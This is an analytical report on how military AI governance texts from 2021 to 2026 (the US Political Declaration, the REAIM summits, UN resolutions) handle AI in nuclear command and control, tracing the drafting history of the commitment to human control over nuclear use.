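# Why military AI governance has largely left out nuclear weapons, and which of its measures can apply to them

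## Nuclear command systems, military AI rules and where the two meet

Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each needs a way to notice an attack, decide whether to use its weapons and get an order to the crews who would fire them. Specialists call the people, procedures and equipment that do this nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Parts of NC3 have used automated data processing since the 1950s, and officers and engineers are now asking which parts could use newer forms of artificial intelligence (AI).

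Since about 2021, governments have issued a series of texts setting out rules for AI in their armed forces, on matters such as testing, training and human responsibility. None is a binding treaty, and they contain little about nuclear weapons beyond a promise that humans will keep control over their use. How much this leaves out depends on what AI does, or could soon do, in nuclear forces.

### From a warning to a launch order

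The US nuclear command system is the best documented. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how it would work during an imagined Russian first strike. The first sign would probably come from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a missile launch. Ground radars would then look for the same missiles. US practice requires independent kinds of sensor to confirm a warning, on the reasoning that a fault that causes a false reading from a satellite is unlikely to cause one from a radar at the same time.

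Officers at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon next convene a series of conference calls, starting with calls about the sensor data. If the signs of an attack grow stronger, a missile attack conference connects the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands the nuclear forces. Only the president can order a nuclear strike. An aide who stays near the president carries a briefcase with war plans and secure communications. The president proves his identity with codes from a card and picks an option.

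The command center turns that choice into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order, and sends it by several radio and satellite routes at once. Submarines receive it while submerged, at very low frequencies that penetrate seawater. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and two people have to act together. Most US weapons also carry an electronic lock that opens only with an authorized code. Commanders can still recall a bomber after these steps, but nobody can disable a land-based missile in flight.

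US doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions, which Shanahan (2025) sets out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Shanahan is a retired lieutenant general who used to direct the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

- Force management is the assignment, training, deployment, maintenance and supply of nuclear forces and weapons.
- Planning is the writing and revision of plans for nuclear use.
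- Situation monitoring is the collection and assessment of information on forces, possible targets and world events.
- Decision-making is the assessment, review and consultation that precede nuclear use.
- Force direction is the carrying out of a decision, including a decision to stop an operation or disable a weapon.

In the imagined attack, the satellites and radars belong to situation monitoring, the calls and the president's choice to decision-making, and the message, codes and locks to force direction. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review divides the same work differently, treating detection and warning as a separate function. The system's boundaries are unclear. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and Shanahan stresses that a great many ordinary sensors, networks and conventional weapon systems feed information into them.

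The time available for the whole sequence depends on posture. Launch on warning allows a state to fire its missiles after it has detected an attack and before the attack lands. US officials usually call this "launch under attack", a phrase that Hays reserves for a launch after the first detonations. Launching on warning gets the missiles away before incoming warheads can destroy them, but it leaves little time to decide. Hays puts the warning of an intercontinental attack at as little as 15 to 30 minutes, and at only minutes for hypersonic, regional or submarine-launched missiles. The second sensor's confirmation, the calls and the transmission of the order all have to fit inside that period, and the president must decide in the time that remains. A president willing to absorb the attack first does not face that deadline. Washington deliberately keeps other states uncertain about which course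 it would take, and US plans contain elements of both.

Much of the interest in AI comes from this deadline. Hays argues that clearer warning data could leave time for longer calls with more people on them. He also warns that acceleration may bypass the sensors needed to corroborate a first indication, and may leave too little time for anyone to really deliberate. The president gets the minutes that software saves only if no one else in the chain uses them.

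### Rule-based software, machine learning and language models

People who disagree about whether AI is already in nuclear forces are often talking about different kinds of software. A 2024 background paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) distinguishes between them.

In a rule-based system, developers write down in advance what the software should do with each input, so its behaviour is predictable and engineers can trace any output back to a rule. Both Cold War superpowers built such software into nuclear command. Hays traces the American systems from the SAGE air-defence network of the 1950s, whose large computers turned radar data into tracks of incoming aircraft, to the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, which automatically filtered cluttered radar returns, and then to satellites that by the 1970s automatically recognised the infrared signature of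 a missile plume. Rule-based software still identifies launches and trajectories, which human operators then validate, and it helps transmit launch orders. It handles unforeseen situations poorly, because someone has to write a new rule for each one.

In machine learning, developers instead give an algorithm a large set of examples, and the algorithm adjusts numerical values, called parameters, until it has captured the statistical patterns in the examples. The trained model then applies those patterns to new data. This approach handles messy inputs such as images and sonar better, but the more parameters a model has, the harder it is to work out why it gave a certain answer. Very few real nuclear crises have occurred, so a model for use in one would have to train largely on simulations or other data that only resemble a real crisis.

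Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, are machine-learning models with billions of parameters, trained on vast amounts of text. They can summarize reports or draft an assessment, but they also hallucinate, meaning that they produce false statements that sound confident. SIPRI quotes the CIA's chief technology officer, who advised treating them like a "crazy, drunk friend". In September 2025 Shanahan still considered them too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions.

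Nuclear forces have used AI for decades if the term includes rule-based software. The evidence that they use machine learning is patchier and varies a good deal by function.

### AI in the five functions, 2025 and 2026

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, analysts interviewed in 2026 for War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, describe nuclear uses of AI as a lower priority at the Pentagon than intelligence analysis, conventional planning and office work. Most of what is on record is consistent with this.

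Most of the activity is in situation monitoring. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the US early-warning systems in service as semi-automated, with software detecting and tracking a possible launch and human operators interpreting it. Several projects would add machine learning to the detection and tracking step. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that estimates from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is likely to be a missile, with the aim of reducing false tracks. This does not show that the software was in use in 2026, and Agahi says it could help if it succeeds.

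A newer plan is the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited bids for it by 24 September 2026. The office wants AI that combines live video, satellite images, radar feeds and classified reports into one picture of space and missile threats, and displays the result within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably two. It also asks for a confidence score on each alert and reasoning that a user can inspect. The alerts should support three ways of working: human in the loop, where the system cannot act until a person approves; human on the loop, where the system can act by itself while a person supervises and can stop it; and fully automated. The request for one product to serve all three suggests that they differ little technically. The same alert can wait for an analyst or trigger the next machine,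 depending on how the user connects it.

The bidding document does not describe the project as part of NC3. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) places it in conventional missile defence, where crews in wars like those in Ukraine and Iran have to ration scarce interceptors. Agahi discusses it under nuclear early warning. Both readings are defensible, because missile tracking done for either purpose can inform the other. Shanahan worries about adjacent systems of this kind.

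People fear both false alarms that carry a machine's authority and the reliance on prediction in this function. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* concerns "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop a missile before it is launched and therefore depend on forecasting the launch. Rhombus Power, which supplies forecasts, has a $200 million contract with the US Air Force. The magazine reports that its product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 proved accurate and some 7,000 did not. The company says its analysis once calmed a flare-up between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for nuclear preparations. The article bases its nuclear conclusion on contracts and commanders' remarks, which are grounds for concern but do not document that AI has been used in nuclear operations.

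The record on AI in nuclear decision-making consists of statements of intent. General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of STRATCOM, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", and he saw opportunities to adopt machine learning in "the nuclear systems architecture". In the same statement he promised to keep a human in the loop for decisions to start or end nuclear use. Six months later Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence of any nuclear-armed state intending to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Cotton's statement makes that hard to accept without qualification. Hays is more careful, writing that STRATCOM is exploring the use of AI but that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put it at the critical decision points. Little had changed by August 2026. Salem, in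 *STRATCOM*, reports a speech in which the command's new head, Admiral Richard Correll, listed AI among the things the Pentagon is integrating and NC3 modernization as a separate item, but did not say that AI would be integrated into NC3.

Congress has set a loose limit on AI in nuclear command. In section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, it declared as policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, such as the validation of orders and the requirement for positive human action to execute a presidential decision.

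The concern about decision-making that deserves most attention is that a language model could shape what officials on the missile attack conference read without their knowing it. An analyst might ask a model to summarize a set of reports, and the summary could then go into an assessment and from there into a briefing. Shanahan wants agencies to disclose any generative AI behind assessments that support nuclear options. The early steps already happen. US agencies were piloting such tools in 2025, and the Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its operations against Iran. The last step, in which the summary reaches a nuclear briefing, is conjecture.

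Planning looks similar, in that the documented use of AI is in conventional military planning. Hays proposes using AI to help adapt nuclear plans during a crisis, simulate an adversary's reactions and, after a first strike, estimate which forces and communication links have survived. He also warns that such tools could offer pre-emptive options faster than political leaders can weigh them, and that their use could slide into automated escalation.

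Force management attracts the least controversy. Hays rates predictive maintenance, equipment diagnostics and training simulators as low-risk, and Shanahan expects AI to be valuable in warhead design and weapon security, though both are describing potential uses.

The established automation in force direction is rule-based and helps carry orders. Scharre and Depp mention a current effort to incorporate AI into NC3's cybersecurity, which protects this function along with the others. A possible next step is software that reroutes messages around jamming or damage. Hays rates that a medium risk because a network that reconfigures itself could accidentally cut a key official out of the conversation. He gives his highest risk rating to AI that executes a strike without human authorization. The former US officials interviewed for ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* cite a Cold War forerunner, the Soviet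 Perimeter system, or Dead Hand, to show that the issue is old. Most American analysts reject any such role for AI. The electronic locks on US weapons are consistent with that view, since their designers meant them to slow the process down.

### The record outside the United States

The discussion above is almost entirely about the United States because it accounts for almost all the public information. SIPRI describes the available information on AI in nuclear forces as severely limited, and relies largely on what states disclose about military AI in general. Researchers at Russia's defence ministry have argued that current models are too opaque and too hard to control to be used easily in the Strategic Rocket Forces. China reportedly uses Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, to improve combat simulations. France's atomic energy commission is developing language models for military intelligence with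 the electronics firm Thales, and the British defence ministry has looked at using language models for cyber defence. India has planned a fleet of 50 AI-enabled surveillance satellites. Pakistan's air force flies nuclear-capable aircraft and has a centre that reportedly works on machine learning, but there is no reliable information on whether the centre's work is connected to those aircraft.

These items date from 2024 or earlier, and few are specifically about nuclear weapons. The clearest exceptions are underwater drones. President Vladimir Putin announced in February 2024 that Poseidon, an autonomous nuclear-armed vehicle, had nearly finished testing. Gebara (2026), testifying to the US Congress, listed a vehicle of this kind among Russia's novel nuclear systems. Kim Jong Un has urged his engineers to put AI into North Korea's equivalents. In these cases, "autonomous" describes how the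 weapon travels and doesn't specify who or what would order it to attack.

An empty entry for China or Pakistan therefore means that outsiders do not know whether there is anything to list. It is not evidence of restraint, nor does it show that something must be there, as worried planners in a rival country may assume.

### Rules for military AI

The rules on military AI have a separate origin. In 2014 states began discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers but does not cover nuclear weapons. In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military applications of AI in general to the convention's review conference. Four broad texts followed. The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) issued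 a Call to Action in 2023, and the United States opened a Political Declaration to other states later that year. In 2024 the second REAIM summit issued a Blueprint for Action, and the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in December.

In the SIPRI study *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) compare these five texts and sort their measures into four groups.

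Awareness-raising measures are statements of principle, red lines and dialogue. China's paper, for example, rules out using AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. Such promises are hard to apply to nuclear weapons. Several of the texts commit states to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, but the International Committee of the Red Cross finds it extremely doubtful that anyone could ever use nuclear weapons in accordance with that law, so a red line about lawful use adds nothing specific to AI. Su and colleagues see more value in red lines on how far states may integrate advanced AI into nuclear forces.

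Responsibility measures hold people accountable and provide the training they need for the task. Under the US declaration, senior officials are to oversee the development and deployment of military AI with high-consequence applications.

Safety measures are meant to prevent accidents. The same declaration calls for states to test and monitor their systems throughout the life cycle, so that critical safety features keep working after deployment.

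Security measures guard the systems against attack and keep the technology from those who would misuse it. In the Blueprint, states call for preventing the use of AI to spread weapons of mass destruction, including to terrorist groups. The nuclear field already has tools for this, such as supplier states' export controls and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep nuclear weapons from non-state actors. Software, however, is harder to stop at a border than a centrifuge. Su and colleagues find little explicit language outside the Blueprint on attacks against the AI itself, such as an adversary feeding false data to a sensor model.

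### The gap

The gap persists despite substantial research. The RAND Corporation published an analysis of AI and the risk of nuclear war in 2018, SIPRI published a long report on AI and strategic stability in 2020, and James Johnson published a book, *AI and the Bomb*, in 2023. Agreements between states cover much less. As of March 2025, Su and colleagues had found no governance framework devoted to AI in nuclear forces. Of the five general texts, they found a commitment on human control over nuclear use only in the Blueprint, which copies the language of a promise that France, the United Kingdom and the United States made in 2022.

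Hays goes further, writing that there are no binding agreements "or even shared norms" on AI in nuclear decisions. There are indeed no binding agreements, but the claim about norms is too strong, given that more than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint, although only four of them have nuclear weapons. Shanahan's description of a consensus in principle rather than in practice is more accurate.

The promise of human control concerns who gives the order. The projects furthest along are in nuclear warning, several steps earlier, and they raise other questions: how often the software is wrong, who tested it, who answers for its errors and what a rival state can find out about it. On a generous reading, the 2022 wording includes warning systems, because it covers actions critical to "informing" a nuclear decision as well as executing one. But Su and colleagues point out that the Blueprint, which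 repeats the wording, does not specify what human control and involvement would consist of. The nuclear promise may therefore cover a program that fuses satellite and radar data for nuclear warning, but it does not set out detailed requirements, and the military AI measures that do, on testing and oversight, make no special provision for such a program.

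## The US declaration and the REAIM summits, 2022 to 2026

France, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote the Blueprint's sentence on human control for a conference about nuclear weapons, two years before the Seoul summit adopted it. In 2023 US officials put the sentence into a draft declaration on military AI and then took it out. Of the first three REAIM texts, only the second contains it. The wording barely changed between versions, but it became steadily less clear who has to maintain the control.

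### Paragraph 5 of the 2022 working paper

The sentence comes from *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a three-page working paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. The conference opened on 1 August 2022, about five months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and much of the paper concerns Russian nuclear rhetoric, test bans and limits on the production of weapon material. Its fifth paragraph lists nine steps to reduce the risk of nuclear war. In step (vii), the three governments promise to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons.

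The term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in the paper, and the promise would apply equally to Cold War rule-based software or a purely mechanical trigger. It became an AI commitment because officials and researchers treated it as one. Su and colleagues, for instance, list it among the few state initiatives that bear directly on AI in nuclear weapons.

The three governments describe the promise as consistent with long-standing policy, so presumably none of them expected to change anything to keep it. They do not define "control" or "involvement", and the word "critical" leaves each government to decide which actions count. The promise also covers only decisions on nuclear use. Read literally, it excludes decisions to put forces on alert or disperse mobile missile launchers, although such steps can alarm an adversary well before anyone considers firing. It is harder to say how much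 a person must do to satisfy the wording.

Step (v) has had less attention but may matter as much, because human control is worth little if the human has no time to think. In it, the three governments undertake to keep procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" in a crisis. But the paper contains no figure for "sufficient". The United States keeps the option of launching on warning, which gives the president only a short time to decide, so "sufficient" has to mean sufficient within existing US plans.

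Su and colleagues infer from steps (v) and (vii) that states should show some restraint in adopting AI for nuclear command and should build in redundancy against accidental use. That is a fair reading of the spirit of the paper, but a government that wanted machine learning in its warning system could still cite step (v) in its favour, since the usual argument for such software is that faster processing gives leaders more time. Neither the final US declaration nor any of the three REAIM texts contains step (v).

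Step (vi), which is easy to confuse with the promise on human control, commits the three to keep their weapons safe, secure and "under persistent positive control" to prevent accidents and unauthorized detonations. Codes, locks and guards serve this purpose by stopping a weapon from going off without an order, but they don't prevent the person giving the order from relying on faulty software.

A working paper records the position of the governments that submit it, so this one bound no other member of the treaty. The three governments offered its steps as elements that the conference might endorse. Their own commitment was a political promise with no reporting or inspection, but its wording, "we will maintain", is more direct than that of the American draft or the Blueprint.

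### Two texts from The Hague, February 2023

The Netherlands organized the first REAIM summit, held in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) counted about 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The summit produced two documents, only one of which contained the nuclear sentence.

The U.S. Department of State's *Political Declaration* (2023) on military AI was a draft that Washington presented for other governments to endorse. A note in the American Journal of International Law, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), counts twelve sets of practices in it and traces them to principles that the Pentagon and NATO had already adopted. The State Department copied paragraph B, on nuclear weapons, from the working paper in which three governments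 had made a promise about their own weapons. It made one change, replacing "we will maintain" with a statement of what states "should maintain", which turned the promise into advice to all states, though the great majority have no nuclear weapons to control.

Some coverage made the paragraph sound stricter than it was. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* presented it as a call to keep AI out of nuclear use entirely. The paragraph requires people to stay in control of certain actions and involved in them, but it does not exclude software. A warning system that relied heavily on machine learning could comply as long as people kept whatever role counts as control.

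The draft as a whole had a mixed reception. Lauren Kahn, then a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, welcomed it, singled out the nuclear paragraph, and hoped that countries beyond NATO and the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries, would sign. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the draft "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". The official objected to non-binding guidelines as a substitute for a treaty, not to anything about nuclear weapons.

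The other document was the Call to Action, which REAIM (2023) issued in the name of the participating governments. Its 25 paragraphs do not mention nuclear weapons. The preamble expresses a general concern about unintended escalation. In paragraph 6 the endorsers commit to working to ensure that humans "remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when they use AI. Paragraph 12, on safeguards and oversight, notes that people have limits "due to constraints in time and capacities". This is the part of the Call most relevant to the nuclear problem. It is also closer to step (v) of the working paper than anything in the later texts, although nothing suggests that the drafters were thinking of a president responding to a missile warning.

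Fifty-seven governments endorsed the Call, including China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The organizers had not invited Russia, and India and Israel did not sign. Such broad support was possible because the Call requires almost nothing. Its verbs are "acknowledge", "recognise", "invite" and "encourage", and a government could endorse it without changing any of its programmes.

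The United States backed two texts in the same week, only one of which included the nuclear sentence. It had written that text by itself, but had to agree on the other with dozens of other countries.

### The declaration without its nuclear paragraph

The State Department then consulted other governments on its draft. The American Journal of International Law reported no endorsing states as late as 30 October 2023. Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. The final text, dated 9 November, has ten measures instead of twelve and omits the draft's sentence on nuclear weapons.

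Bonnie Jenkins, then the under secretary of state for arms control, spoke at the launch event on 13 November. According to Su and colleagues, consultations with allies had suggested that AI and nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion". This explanation is weak, because France and the United Kingdom, two of the closest US allies, had endorsed the same sentence sixteen months earlier. Analysts differ on whether the difficulty lay with other allies, with extending the promise to more states, or with something else.

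The revision weakened only parts of the text. The draft's opening paragraph required compliance with the law of armed conflict when states use AI in war. The final version keeps that requirement and adds that all military use of AI must comply with applicable international law. However, it has states implement the measures at "relevant stages" of a system's life cycle, rather than "across the life cycle" as in the draft.

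Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, reproduce the final text with a commentary. Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, had helped to develop it. The ten measures are as follows:

- States should adopt these principles in their armed forces (A) and take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of AI within international law (B).
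- Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with high-consequence applications (C).
- States should reduce unintended bias (D) and make sure that the people involved exercise appropriate care (E).
- The state's own defence personnel should be able to audit the methods, data sources and documentation behind a system (F).
- Training should give users and approving officers enough understanding of a system's limits to guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking (G).
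- Each system should have an explicit, well-defined use (H).
- Testing should be rigorous and should continue over the system's whole life, with monitoring of systems that keep learning after deployment (I).
- Safeguards should allow operators to detect unintended behaviour and, for example, switch the system off (J).

Removing the nuclear paragraph did not exempt nuclear systems from the declaration. Steene and Jenks explain that "military AI capabilities" covers decision aids for leaders at every level and the fusion of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance data, as well as weapons. According to a US fact sheet on the declaration, its norms apply regardless of a system's function or the scope of its potential effects. On that reading, a program that merges satellite and radar data for nuclear warning falls under all ten measures. Several of them would also be more demanding for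 such a program, because under the commentary the rigour of testing and the strength of safeguards depend on the harm that a failure could do.

The deletion removed any requirement that a person take part in a particular decision. The opening paragraph refers to a "responsible human chain of command and control", and measure G to the judgement of users, but none of the ten measures reserves a decision for a human. In their commentary, Steene and Jenks illustrate measure J with automatic self-destruct systems on space rockets, which are safer than manual ones because they react faster. This reasoning is plainly right for a rocket that has veered off course, but applied to nuclear use it would favour removing people from the process, which only the deleted paragraph directly ruled out.

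Two of the surviving measures also have limits that matter for nuclear forces. Measure C covers development and deployment but not use, which the commentary assigns to Measures B, E and G. Measure F, as Steene and Jenks stress, gives only a state's own defence personnel a right to look inside a system. A rival government would learn nothing from it about the quality of another state's warning software.

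The declaration has no legal force and does not change existing legal obligations. But endorsing states say they "will" implement the measures, publicize their commitment and release "appropriate information" on what they have done. These commitments go well beyond the Call to Action, though each state decides what information is appropriate to release.

The number of endorsers kept growing, from 47 in mid-November 2023, as reported in Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023), to 54 by March 2024. Su and colleagues counted 58 by late November 2024. In March, 161 participants from 60 countries met to plan three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

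### Seoul, September 2024

South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit on 9 and 10 September 2024. One passage in the study by Su and colleagues mistakenly puts it in November, but their footnote has the correct dates. According to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in military* (2024), 96 governments attended. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says 61 governments supported the summit's outcome document, the Blueprint for Action.

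Paragraph 5 of the Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) restored the sentence that the Americans had dropped ten months earlier. Its core, from "human control and involvement" to the end, matches the working paper word for word. The drafters put their passage on the spread of weapons of mass destruction before it, and added after it that the sentence is "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". The addition presumably reassured governments that want abolition and did not want to seem to accept nuclear weapons as long as humans controlled them.

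They also changed the grammar. In the working paper three governments "will maintain" human control, and in the American draft states "should maintain" it. The Blueprint says it is "especially crucial to maintain" human control, without specifying who must do so. Its opening line addresses the whole list to "all stakeholders", including companies and universities, which have no control over nuclear use. The verb "commit" appears three times in the Blueprint, each time for further discussion, dialogue or cooperation on capacity-building. GZERO Media (2024) described the result as a non-binding agreement "promising to keep nuclear weapons solely in human control". The agreement is non-binding, but "promising" is too strong, because the sixty-one governments agreed that human control is very important without committing to maintain it.

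That agreement still has some value. The S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore (RSIS, 2025) sees in paragraph 5 a growing consensus about the risks to strategic stability, and lists it among the points from which firmer norms could develop. Among the nuclear-armed states, France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States endorsed the document, while China, India, Israel, North Korea and Russia did not. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had written the sentence, so Pakistan was the only nuclear-armed state that the summit added. Because Pakistan's rival India did not endorse the document, only one side in South Asia backs the wording.

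China's decision not to endorse the Blueprint is the hardest to interpret. China had endorsed the Call to Action in 2023 and sent a delegation to Seoul. Paragraph 5 is an obvious possible reason, since GZERO Media noted that, according to the White House, China had earlier refused to commit itself to leaving nuclear decisions to humans. But two months later President Xi Jinping joined President Joe Biden in a statement on human control over nuclear use, which he would hardly have done if China rejected the principle. China may have objected to the form of the text, the forum or one of the other nineteen paragraphs.

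The nuclear sentence, in paragraph 5, is also separate from the rest of the Blueprint. Paragraph 4 lists the high-impact applications that deserve particular attention from policymakers: weapons, decision support for combat operations, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. It does not list nuclear warning or command. The practical measures are in paragraphs 9 to 11, and the Blueprint does not connect them to paragraph 5. Under these measures, responsibility can never pass to machines, users should be able to understand and trace what a system produces, and governments should discuss testing protocols, national oversight, continuous monitoring and confidence-building measures (steps states take to reduce mistrust and misreading).

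### A Coruña, February 2026

Spain held the third summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, though it was originally due in September 2025 (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026). Its outcome document, the Pathways to Action, was meant to be more practical than the two earlier texts. In paragraph 7, REAIM declares that "the time has come to take steps towards operationalization" of the principles in those texts.

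For most of those principles the Pathways do contain steps:

- Testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV), the checks that show whether a system meets its specification and works for its purpose, should tie each system to the uses for which it has passed them, with certification where appropriate.
- Armed forces should keep audit trails, report incidents and review operations afterwards.
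- They should protect their data against poisoning, the deliberate insertion of false or misleading examples.
- Each government should consider naming a senior official for responsible military AI.
- Governments should consider crisis-communication arrangements that would reduce the risk of unintended escalation.

The word "nuclear" does not appear in any of the document's 28 paragraphs, and the document also omits the Blueprint's passage on weapons of mass destruction. Paragraph 11 does, however, raise the possibility that artificial general intelligence or even superintelligence could outpace methods of checking AI. The document's only remaining link to the Blueprint's sentence on nuclear weapons is its statement that the Pathways build on the Blueprint.

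The Pathways' failure to repeat the commitment to human control over nuclear use matters even if the Blueprint still stands, because the Pathways are supposed to turn principles into procedures and this principle had the fewest procedures behind it. Paragraph 12 comes nearest to providing them. Under it, AI systems that advise on decisions should support human judgement without replacing it, and the degree of human involvement should depend on the function, the context, the technology and human factors such as training and fatigue. This is a sensible starting point for a missile-warning crew that may be tired after a night shift. But it also makes human involvement a matter of degree, to be weighed against "risks and benefits", whereas the 2022 promise covered all critical actions.

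Fewer governments signed than before. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026), a Reuters report, put the share at around a third of those attending, and the version in Dawn gives the figures as 35 of 85. RSIS (2026) counted 40 endorsers three weeks later, and by July the Spanish foreign ministry's page for REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45. The list includes France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, but not China, India, Israel, North Korea, Russia or the United States.

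The American absence was new, since the United States had endorsed both earlier REAIM texts. China had endorsed only the first, the Call to Action. The Reuters report in Dawn omits China from the endorsers at both earlier summits, but Lee's *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, Reuters' own report from Seoul, confirms that China had backed the Call to Action. Delegates told Waldersee that strained relations between the United States and its European allies, and doubts about where those relations were heading, had made some countries reluctant to sign joint texts. None of these accounts links the low turnout to nuclear weapons, and the text did not mention them, so it gave no government a nuclear reason to refuse.

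Like its predecessors, the Pathways document is not legally binding. Many of its paragraphs open with firm verbs such as "ensure", "conduct" and "maintain", but the list as a whole is an invitation to "all stakeholders, as applicable". Governments are to share information on their policies only "where consistent with national security", a condition that could exclude almost everything about nuclear forces. The US refusal to sign did not cancel anything the United States had agreed to earlier, including the 2022 promise and the Blueprint. Of those two, only the 2022 promise states what the governments themselves will do about human control of nuclear weapons. RSIS doubts whether there will be a fourth summit, and argues that any further meeting would need to do more than produce another outcome document.

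## The United Nations and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In December 2025, two months before the summit in A Coruña, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it, including all three that made the 2022 promise on human control.

Until then, diplomats had mostly dealt with autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons separately. One group met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons under a convention that does not cover nuclear weapons, while another discussed nuclear weapons at the review conferences of the NPT, a treaty to which four of the nuclear-armed states do not belong.

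### The autonomous-weapons talks

States' longest-running debate about human control of weapons is in the talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Bruun and colleagues report that a group of governmental experts has led the talks since 2017. Even if the convention covered nuclear weapons, the talks would leave out most uses of AI in nuclear forces, because software that detects a missile launch or summarizes intelligence for a president doesn't attack anything by itself.

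Nuclear-armed states are better represented in the convention than in the NPT. All of them except North Korea are among its 128 parties. The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

By 2019 the experts had agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. Progress since then has been slow. In 2025 most states backed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" but disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that humanitarian law already implicitly requires such control. The United States said it was useful guidance but not an existing legal requirement. India and Israel asked whether it would apply at every stage from design to use.

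Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, find that these talks have shaped the debate on human control of nuclear weapons, but that states disagree about applying the talks' principles to those weapons. They are hard to apply because human control, as discussed in Geneva, is supposed to keep an attack lawful, for example by letting a person judge whether a target is military or civilian. An officer looking at a missile warning has to judge whether there is an attack at all. Wording that makes control depend on context does not help that officer until somebody describes the nuclear context.

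The experts' mandate ran out in 2026. At a review conference that ended on 21 November, the parties agreed to work toward an accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and the parties did not decide whether the accord would have legal force. If the parties meet the 2028 deadline, they will have spent fourteen years on conventional weapons alone.

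### Resolution 79/239 and the general debate

The General Assembly took up military AI only in 2024, as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs notes in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. On 24 December that year it adopted resolution 79/239, its first on the subject. The sponsors were the Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two REAIM summits. In the First Committee, where all UN members vote on disarmament texts before they go to the full Assembly, 165 countries voted for the draft, six abstained, and only North Korea and Russia voted against.

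The resolution concerns military AI in general. It lists the risks of an arms race, miscalculation, escalation, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the technology to armed groups, and encourages states to address them. All of these risks could arise in nuclear forces, but the resolution contains no commitment on human control over nuclear use.

Its scope still matters for nuclear forces. The Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect views on military AI other than autonomous weapons, a category that includes intelligence analysis, threat detection and decision support. The Geneva talks leave out these functions, and most of the nuclear projects on record involve them.

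Secretary-General António Guterres reported in June 2025, after receiving 49 submissions, 31 of them from states. The year before, 73 states had answered a similar request about autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues take the difference as a sign that governments have less developed positions on the wider subject of military AI. They list eleven priorities for future talks that states named in their submissions, none of which mentions nuclear weapons. But in his own conclusions, Guterres urged every nuclear-armed state to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

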